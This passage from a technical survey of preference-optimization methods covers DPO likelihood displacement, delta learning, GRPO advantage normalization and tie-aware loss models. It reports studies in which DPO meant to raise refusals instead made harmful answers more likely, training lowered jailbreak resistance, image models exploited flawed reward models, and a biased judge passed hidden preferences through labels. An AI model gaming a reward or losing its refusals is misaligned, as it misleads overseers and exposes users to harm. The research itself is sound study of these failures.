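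Razin and colleagues used single-token responses to test whether long shared texts are necessary. The model read a statement and answered whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen answer, they ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
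|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

The last fall is the largest for Llama 3 but does little harm, because the model still outputs "yes". The first three falls are catastrophic. In each, the two answers had similar meanings, and tokens with the opposite meaning became more likely.

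The theory in the paper explains how that can happen. A model's last layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's representation of the text so far. Training on No over Never moves that representation along the vector for No minus the vector for Never. As a toy example, let the first number in each vector stand for negative meaning and the second for how common the word is as a short answer:

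| Token | Vector | Inner product with (No − Never) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 |

The vector for No minus the vector for Never is (−1, 1). Both words are negative, but Never is more so, so the difference points away from negative meaning and Yes gains the most. Training also changes the vectors for No and Never directly, which helps No, but not enough in these experiments.

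This seems to contradict a theorem by Yuan and colleagues that the chosen response always gains probability when both responses are a single token. Real training usually changes both the representation and the last layer, but the theorem assumes that only the last layer changes, so the movement in the toy example can't occur in its setting.

### Which pairs cause the most displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

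CHES = S(A)·S(B) − |S(A)|²

S(A) is the sum of the model's last-layer representations at each position in response A, just before it predicts the next token. The formula replaces the gradients in the entanglement condition with these sums, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

Two identical responses have a CHES score of exactly zero, so despite its name, CHES doesn't simply measure how alike two responses are. The highest scores go to pairs in which S(B) points the same way as S(A) but is longer. For example, if S(A) has length 10 and S(B) has length 15, the score is 150 − 100 = 50. With the lengths reversed, it is 150 − 225 = −75. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between representations of different responses in UltraFeedback were positive. A longer rejected response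 therefore tends to raise the score, and many of the highest-scoring pairs had one.

The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each set with DPO. The higher the CHES score, the more log-probability the chosen responses lost, except in the lowest-scoring set, where their log-probability rose.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did much worse. Pal and colleagues had suggested it as a warning sign, but when Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by it, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every set. The same happened when they ranked pairs by the inner product of the two final representations. The token-by-token calculation suggests that edit distance fails because it counts a one-digit change the same at the start of a solution as at the end, although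 only the early change leaves a long shared ending. It also misses the similarity between two refusals that share few words but have nearly the same representation.

### A model that learned to refuse less

In one experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, that response was the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Because both models already refused most of the requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

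| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. DPO had made the chosen refusals less probable and harmful answers more probable. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

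Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. It discarded 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

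The experiment can't separate similarity in quality from similarity in representation, because two refusals are usually close in both. It also doesn't show that displacement is always a problem. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following and that displacement in that setting may usually be benign.

### Remedies and their costs

IPO doesn't prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not either probability alone. Razin and colleagues saw the same failures with IPO as with DPO. Other remedies act on the chosen response, the rejected response or the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

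Pal and colleagues' version, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response falls below its original probability:

loss = −log σ(m − λ × max(0, −r(A))), where r(A) = β × log(π(A) / π_ref(A))

In the earlier case, with β = 0.1, 408 loses 1 unit of log-probability, 418 loses 4 and the margin is still 0.3. With λ = 5, DPOP subtracts a penalty of 0.5 from that margin, leaving −0.2, so the loss treats the pair as misranked. But *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPOP can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without making the chosen response more probable.

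Another common fix adds α times the SFT loss on the chosen response. The push on the chosen response then has the coefficient β × σ(−m) + α. At the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO contributes at most 0.1 to this coefficient and SFT contributes 1, so the model mostly imitates the chosen responses, and more so as the margin grows. Cho and colleagues warn that this can move the model far from the reference model, while a small α may not stop the displacement.

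Bounded-DPO replaces π(B), the probability of the rejected response, with a mixture in the loss, λπ(B) + (1 − λ)π_ref(B). With λ at 0.5, pushing π(B) to zero can improve the log-odds by no more than 0.69, so any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. For a dataset of one pair, the chosen response provably keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. However, the model also gains little from suppressing a response that really is bad.

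Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's reward by a number f slightly below 1. In the second row of the entanglement table, f = 0.75 would change the effect on the chosen response from −1 to +0.25 and on the rejected response from −4 to −1.75, so the gap would grow by 2 instead of 3. Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen response ends up more probable than under DPO when the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and less probable when it is negative. It was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. The gap ends up smaller than under DPO when the inner product is less than the squared length of the rejected gradient, as it was for 81.7% of the pairs. They recommend keeping f close to 1, and report better results than DPO on a benchmark of conversations.

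One of their examples of a troublesome pair has "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected response. But if the texts are identical, DPO's update is exactly zero, so it can't make the chosen response less likely. Training on this pair with DPO-Shift would be a weak form of SFT, since a fraction 1 − f of the push toward the chosen response remains.

Yuan and colleagues propose scaling the two gradients to the same length. The gradients' inner product then can't exceed the squared length of either one, so a small step on the pair can't lower the probability of the chosen response. They also suggest concentrating the update on the tokens that distinguish the two responses.

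*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. Let t be a response's current probability divided by its reference probability. DPO's penalty is built from the function t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37 rather than t = 1. The paper proves that DPO also solves a version of the training problem in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. In that version, if a response outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, the best solution cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less. The paper's method, SquaredPO, instead uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In effect, β doubles when a response's probability halves, so the penalty gets stronger as the probability falls.

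They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the model before training:

| Passes through the data | Win rate, SquaredPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of those that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO protected the model from the harm of long training, but it never did much better than the untrained model. DPO did slightly better after one pass, but that could be chance, and the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for SquaredPO. This evidence gives a developer who makes only one pass little reason to switch to SquaredPO.

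### When similar pairs do nothing and when they do harm

The theorem about self-rewarding rounds in an earlier section says that the update vanishes as two responses converge, while the refusal experiment suggests that similar responses can ruin a model. Both can be true. Let d be the difference g(A) − g(B). In one small step,

growth of the gap in log-probability ≈ C × |d|²

change in log π(A) ≈ C × g(A)·d

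If the responses are identical, d is zero and the update changes nothing. As d shrinks, both effects shrink, but the growth of the gap shrinks faster because it depends on the square of d. For example, suppose g(A) has length 10 and g(B) has length 11 in the same direction, so d has length 1. For each unit the gap grows, the chosen response loses 10 units of log-probability and the rejected response loses 11. If the gradients had the same lengths but were unrelated, the gap would grow by 221 units in one step and the chosen response would gain 100.

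A few steps on a very similar pair therefore do almost nothing. But the weight σ(−m) stays near 0.5 until the model separates the two responses, so the pair keeps changing the model for as long as training lasts. If the rejected response has the longer gradient, separating them can lower the chosen response's probability by far more than it widens the gap. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both responses become more probable instead. If the responses differ only in their last few tokens, the gradients from the shared opening cancel and most of the update goes to the tokens that differ.

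Small changes in probability can also add up across pairs. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of most other responses barely changed. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to responses having similar meanings, so that an update on one affects others. Pairs of refusals may be especially prone to this, because making one refusal less likely also makes refusals to other prompts less likely.

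A small gradient does not always produce a small step, because Adam, the optimizer most developers use, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. A few pairs of similar responses have little influence when most pairs in the dataset differ more, but if every pair is similar, as in late rounds of self-rewarding training, Adam scales their small gradients back up.

### Near-equal rewards in GRPO

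GRPO doesn't use pairs, but it can also turn a tiny difference into a full-sized update. It gives each response in a group an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Rewards of two responses | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
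| 0.701 and 0.700 | +1 and −1 | +0.0005 and −0.0005 |
| 0.700 and 0.700 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Because of the division, a difference of 0.001 counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, while an exact tie counts for nothing. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which reduces the advantages slightly when the rewards are this close.)

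Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". They studied text-to-image models, where reward models often give similar images almost the same score. During training with one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the colours became oversaturated. They blame the division, because it turns small scoring errors into large updates.

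The mathematical argument overstates the case a little. The gradient does contain a factor of 1 divided by the standard deviation, but the differences between rewards shrink along with the standard deviation. The average squared advantage is always 1, so a near-tied group gets an update of the usual size, not a larger one. This is still a problem, because the group should get a smaller update. The darkening images also don't prove that the division was the cause, because training against a flawed reward model for long enough can exploit its flaws without any division.

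Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues report less exploitation of the reward model and a 5.84-point gain on their own benchmark of how well images match their prompts. The method still divides by the standard deviation. If the comparisons put four almost equal images in a consistent order, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the same as for four very different images. The method therefore depends on comparisons being more reliable than scores. This may be true for images, but AI judges of text often choose between close responses based on the order in which they are shown.

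One simpler fix is to drop every group in which all rewards are equal. Those groups have zero advantages anyway, so dropping them mainly saves computation and leaves room in the batch for groups with nonzero advantages. This is enough when every answer is scored as either right or wrong, because the rewards can't be nearly equal without being identical. For rewards such as 0.701 and 0.700, a developer would need the other simpler fix, a minimum standard deviation.

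The other is to drop the division, so that the update shrinks with the difference in reward. The size of the update then depends on the scale of the rewards, and rare outcomes get less weight. On problems with right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore scales up rare successes and rare failures five times as much as outcomes in evenly split groups.

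Dropping the division also assumes that a small difference in reward means a small difference in quality. If a reward model scores the correct answer, 408, at 0.701 and the wrong answer, 418, at 0.700, the division turns that small gap into a strong update toward 408. Without the division, the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

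## What the model picks up from the difference between two responses

The DPO update on a pair cancels whatever the two responses share and keeps what differs. These differences add up over the dataset, so a small difference that recurs in every pair can outweigh a large one that varies from pair to pair. If the chosen response has one more heading than the rejected one in each of 16,384 pairs, and each extra heading pushes the model one unit, the total push is 16,384 units. A difference ten times as large that favours the chosen or the rejected response at random adds up to only about 1,280 units (10 × √16,384), because most of it cancels.

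In this sense, pair training teaches a direction. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses this deliberately, training on pairs such as an angry and a neutral reply to the same message. The number of DPO steps controls how strong the emotion becomes.

### From three bold sections to eighty-one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had Llama 3.2 3B write responses with an exact number of bold section headings, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then asked it to include bold sections in answers to new prompts, without saying how many.

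| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section responses lowered the number of sections it wrote, since it already wrote more than three. Training it to prefer three-section responses to two-section ones raised the number almost fourteenfold, and in one answer nearly every word became a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing, so DPO alone doesn't add sections.

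Nothing in the pairs tells the model where to stop. Suppose training makes a response 1.65 times as probable for each extra section. Ten extra sections then make it about 150 times as probable, although no training pair differed by more than one. (SFT on nine sections also overshot, so part of the effect may come from the model's own tendency to run on once it starts using bold.)

### Learning from two weaker models

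Geng and colleagues call the gap between two responses a delta, and argue that it can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes. They removed from UltraFeedback every response from models roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen responses cut Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

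A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B's own responses, generated by always taking the most probable token, as the chosen responses and the 3B version's as the rejected ones. The 8B model could already produce the chosen responses, so any gain had to come from the contrast. With 50,000 prompts, the average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses gave 62.7. The gain is small enough to be chance, but reversing the labels moved the score the other way, as the hypothesis predicts.

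In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from much stronger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labeled the 3B model's answer as better, without grading. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9. The method evidently works even when many individual pairs are labeled wrong, as long as the larger model is better on average.

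The responses in these pairs were not nearly identical, with an average embedding similarity of only 0.115, about the same as in the original Tülu data. They were not nearly tied in quality either. In a further experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average gap in grades between the two models with the gain from training. Wider gaps gave larger gains up to a gap of about 0.55 points, then the gains levelled off. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs were past that point.

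Two of the 21 pairings made the student model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Training made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely (likelihood displacement again), and Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm because both were much better than the student's own responses.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that a wider gap between the two responses helps mostly by raising that quality. The 21 pairings don't separate the two effects, because improving the chosen response usually also widens the gap. In Geng and colleagues' data, improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they matched the student's level. The result of the bold-section test is harder to explain by the quality of the chosen responses,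 since they were worse than the model's own by the measure used.

The difference between two responses also includes traits that nobody intended to teach. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests, than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its resistance score is 57.6, compared with 71.1 for the smaller model. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's cut its resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu data also cut it, to 79.1, so the Qwen models can explain only part of the fall.

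### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and θ* is a hidden list of weights. The right answer is yes if θ*·x is positive and no otherwise. The student and two teachers are classifiers, each with its own weights. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and θ*. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%.

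Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. The argument then has three steps:

1. When the teachers agree on an input, the two pushes cancel. When they disagree, the student's weights move by a multiple of x or −x.
2. Averaged over all inputs, the movement follows v, the better teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's, with both scaled to length one.
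3. The better teacher lies closer to θ*, so v always has a component pointing towards θ*. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors.

A small movement along v improves the student if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) > α_0 × (e_0 · e_v)

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with θ*. The vectors e_0 and e_v are the parts of the student's weights and of v perpendicular to θ*. The left side measures the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For an 80% student with teachers at 70% and 60%, the paper shows that at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

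The improvement in this example can be tiny, though, and it depends on whether the teachers make the same mistakes. The paper's formulas for the direction of training give these accuracies for the 80% student:

| Errors of the two teachers | Best accuracy reached during training | Accuracy if training never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80.2% | 57% |
| In the same direction, larger in the weaker teacher | 87% | 85% |

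If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, v consists mostly of mistakes, and long training leaves the student worse than either teacher. Subtraction removes most of the mistakes when the teachers share them, which leaves a much cleaner signal. A model and its smaller sibling probably share more errors than two unrelated models do, which may be one reason the Qwen pairs worked so well. The second row is also the best theoretical argument for using near-identical responses, because their shared faults cancel in the same way.

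### Correct and incorrect reasoning

Two long solutions to the same mathematics problem can differ in their answers, plans, arithmetic and wording. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correctness of the answer matters. They had a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model write solutions to 3,500 problems, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers.

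Before this training, the model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and training it on pairs of incorrect solutions gave the worst, 71.9%. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones gave a score between those two. On science and engineering questions, the four scores ranged from 56.6% to 57.3% and were slightly higher when the rejected solution was incorrect.

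Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That fits the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, but it doesn't explain the reversed pairs well. Correct solutions usually contain better reasoning, so reversing the pairs should have taught the model worse reasoning.

Other explanations seem more likely. The researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, and the best of several noisy scores will often beat the starting score even if the model learned nothing. DPO also widens margins largely by making rejected responses less probable, as *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) observed on reasoning tasks. All the solutions came from the same 4B model, so training in either order may have moved the student away from a habit those solutions shared. Errors also may not share a single direction,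 since one solution drops a minus sign and another misreads the question. The updates from different problems would then partly cancel, whichever solution is labeled as preferred.

Reversed labels do clear damage when the difference between responses is consistent. They cut the number of bold sections to 1.1 and lowered Llama's average in the test against the smaller Llama model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flipping a growing share of the labels in UltraFeedback lowered DPO's win rate against a model trained on the original labels from 50% to 34.5%. The mathematics result gives reason to doubt that answer labels provide most of the signal in long solutions, but it doesn't show that which response is better is unimportant.

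Lee and colleagues next tested which differences between the responses were useful for training. They used 16,500 pairs in which a 32B model's solution was chosen over a 3B model's, both from the s1 family of open reasoning models. A judge model scored each solution on five qualities, including factual accuracy, arithmetic and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one quality gave a score on hard mathematics within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full dataset. Selecting pairs by step coherence was the most consistently effective.

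The evidence for step coherence specifically is thin. Of the 1,000 pairs with the widest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for overall plan coherence. The paper compares its selected subsets with the full dataset and the untrained model, but not with random subsets of the same size, so 5,000 random pairs might have done nearly as well.

In another experiment, the 3B model always supplied the rejected solution while the chosen one came from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose. The judged gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, but the chosen solutions also got better, so it is unclear which change raised the scores, as with the 21 Qwen pairings.

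### Revising a response instead of writing a new one

A developer can try to remove extra differences that obscure the useful one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called CLAIR. Llama 3 8B wrote a response to each of 32,000 prompts, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo revised it while keeping most of the text. The revision became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. In one example, the revision corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three but kept the same outline.

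The researchers compared these pairs with three other datasets built on the same prompts. Overlap is the share of distinct tokens in the two responses that appear in both. The last two columns show how many points the best of 18 checkpoints gained or lost on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Chosen over rejected | Overlap | Edit distance, characters | DPO | Best anchored loss |
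|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the model's original | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two of the model's own, ranked by a judge | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two by other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer over the model's own | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The last row is the most informative control. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen text in both the first and last rows, but the last row's new answers differ from the model's own in many irrelevant ways. Training on that contrast made the model worse, although SFT on the same new answers improved it by 2.45 points. This suggests that the answers were good enough to imitate, but that their differences from the model's own were a poor training signal. Training rewards looked similar for both datasets, so a developer watching only them would have missed the problem.

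Plain DPO gained little from the revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame its freedom to lower the probability of both responses, and propose anchored preference optimization (APO), which fixes the direction in which each response should move. With r(A) and r(B) as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the two versions are

APO-zero: loss = −σ(r(A)) + σ(r(B))

APO-down: loss = σ(r(A)) − σ(r(A) − r(B))

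APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than what the model usually writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, which suits chosen responses that are worse than what the model can already write. On the revisions, APO-zero gained 7.65 points and APO-down lost 1.05. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, cites the same concern about minimally different pairs as a reason for using DPOP.

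The advantage of revisions shrank or reversed on other tests. On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, the best results were 5.95 points for revisions and 5.35 for the model's own judged pairs, and under plain DPO the judged pairs were slightly ahead. On AlpacaEval, the judged pairs scored 7.6 points and the revisions 5.1. The two responses in a self-generated pair were already nearly as similar to each other as those in a revision pair, so revision removed less of the irrelevant difference than might be expected.

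### How much reward for how much difference

Revision needs a stronger model. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, look for well-isolated differences among responses that a developer already has. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the difference that matters by the total difference:

DCRM = (σ(external margin) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For the pencil pair, e is 1 and p is 0.5. If the external margin is 1, DCRM is about 0.092. For two essays with the same margin, but with e at 400 and p at 30, DCRM is about 0.0005, or about 170 times lower.

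Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the external margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. This doesn't prove that DCRM caused the gains, because self-generated pairs had the highest DCRM and also have other advantages, such as showing the model its own mistakes.

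A more direct test changes only how the responses are paired. Best-of-N² pairing checks every combination of the five responses and keeps the pair with the highest DCRM, instead of matching the best response with the worst. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Model trained | Author of the responses | Widest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
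| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The gains are modest but require no extra responses. There was no gain with Llama 2's own responses, probably because they were already so alike that the widest-margin pairs were close to the best available.

When Huang and Goyal dropped the external margin from the formula and chose Llama 2's closest responses by similarity alone, training raised the win rate only from 12.6% to 14.8%. Choosing the most similar responses had removed useful differences as well as useless ones.

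DCRM can overrate near-identical pairs because its denominator is so small for them. If the reward model fails to detect the wrong digit in the pencil pair and gives a margin of 0.01, which could be pure error, DCRM is still about 0.001. This is twice the score of the two essays, which have a margin of 1. A developer using DCRM on very close pairs would also need to set a minimum margin.

Huang and Goyal also found a case in which consistency did harm. They paired answers by Gemma 2 9B with answers by Mistral 7B and labelled them in two ways. When a reward model chose the winner, which was Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 14.2% to 20.0% on AlpacaEval. When Gemma's answer always won, it fell to 10.3%. The texts were the same in both cases. Gemma used more emojis, and the second model picked up that style. (The fixed labels did slightly better on Arena-Hard, so the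 damage wasn't uniform.)

This seems to contradict delta learning, in which the larger model's answer is also always preferred. The results may differ because Geng and colleagues paired models from one family. Two sizes of Qwen presumably share most of their style, so the consistent difference between their answers is mainly in capability. Gemma and Mistral differ in both ability and style, and style may be easier to learn.

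### When near-identical texts make good teaching material

None of these experiments used pairs as close as 408 and 418. CLAIR's revisions still differed from the originals by about 1,100 characters, and the pairs that DCRM selected from Llama 3.2's own responses differed by 356 token edits on average. The argument for using pairs that differ by a word or a digit rests on the principle of cancellation and on controls showing that irrelevant differences can spoil a good contrast.

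The pencil pair is good material by that principle because its two responses differ in correctness and nothing else. A single pair may teach the model little more than to write 0 instead of 1 in one sum. A thousand pairs with different sums and different mistakes share only the fact that the chosen answer is correct. But if a developer created every wrong answer by adding 10 to the correct one, the chosen answer would also always be the smaller number. The model could then reduce its loss by preferring smaller numbers, without getting any better at arithmetic.

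The two paraphrased answers about the library's opening time make a poor training pair because neither is better. If a judge breaks ties by picking the longer answer, the pair mostly teaches the model to prefer length, because the answers differ in little else. Isolating a difference makes the model learn more strongly whatever the labels reward, intended or not. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a biased judge could pass on an unrelated preference through its labels alone, even though an unbiased model had written both responses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models trained on subsets of ordinary preference data that shared a slight bias.

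Pairs that teach useful but different things can also interfere with each other. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built preference data from several pairs of weak models, each from a different family. Training Qwen3 8B on the mixed data did worse than using the best single source, and training on one source after another left it worse than before. They then trained a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each source and merged the adapters. With three sources, this raised the average on reasoning benchmarks by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best source alone. Some of that advantage may come from averaging several training runs, but the result suggests that a consistent difference within each source is worth preserving.

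Developers can check for unwanted consistent differences before training by comparing the chosen responses as a group with the rejected ones. Huang and Goyal had a language model name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs, and then those between answers written before and after training. For Llama 2, the differences that were common in the training pairs, including irrelevant ones such as tone and writing style, were also common between the answers from before and after training.

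## Training on ties as ties and doubtful labels as doubtful

Developers have usually left close pairs out. The Llama 3 team discarded pairs without a clear winner, and the developers of Qwen2, another 2024 model family, used a reward model to pick only the most and least preferred of several responses. Chen and colleagues object that this wastes judgements that were expensive to collect. They cite the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who argued in 1967 that a model that doesn't allow ties loses some of the information in the judgements.

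When one essay is clearer and another has better evidence, a labeller who calls them equally good shows the developer that the first essay's clarity is worth about as much as the second's evidence. The developer loses that information by forcing the labeller to choose or by discarding the pair.

### Models with a third outcome

The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, so it needs an extension before it can use ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, a labeller perceives the difference in reward with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. With d = r(A) − r(B), this gives

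P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν × e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × e^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

Here ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With ν = 1, Davidson's model is equivalent to asking two independent Bradley–Terry labellers, who each see half the difference in reward, and recording a tie if they disagree.

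| Difference in reward | Bradley–Terry: A wins | Rao–Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 29%, 50%, 21% | 28%, 50%, 23% |
| 1 | 73% | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

The two models also differ in the odds of A winning rather than B. At a difference of 1, Davidson's odds are 2.7 to 1, the same as Bradley–Terry's, while Rao and Kupper's are 4.4 to 1.

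Chen and colleagues use either model in DPO by replacing d with the implicit margin m. The loss is −log P(A wins) for a clear pair and −log P(tie) for a tie. The loss on a tie is lowest at m = 0, where the update is zero. If a tied pair has a margin of 3, the update pulls the two responses back together with a weight of 0.85 under Rao–Kupper and 0.32 under Davidson. Ordinary DPO starts by pushing a tied pair apart with a weight of 0.5, in favor of whichever response is labeled the winner.

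Liu and colleagues also apply the Rao–Kupper model to reward models. Their formula gives the error in the measured reward difference when labellers must break ties at random. With α = log 3, a true difference of 1 is measured as 0.77 and a difference of 0.2 as 0.15, and the error never exceeds 0.51, so it is proportionally largest for close pairs. For existing datasets without ties, they propose correcting the loss for this shrinkage. They also had open language models add tie labels to a dataset, and fine-tuning with the tie model beat fine-tuning with Bradley–Terry, but they had no human tie labels to test it on.

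### Ties in ordinary DPO

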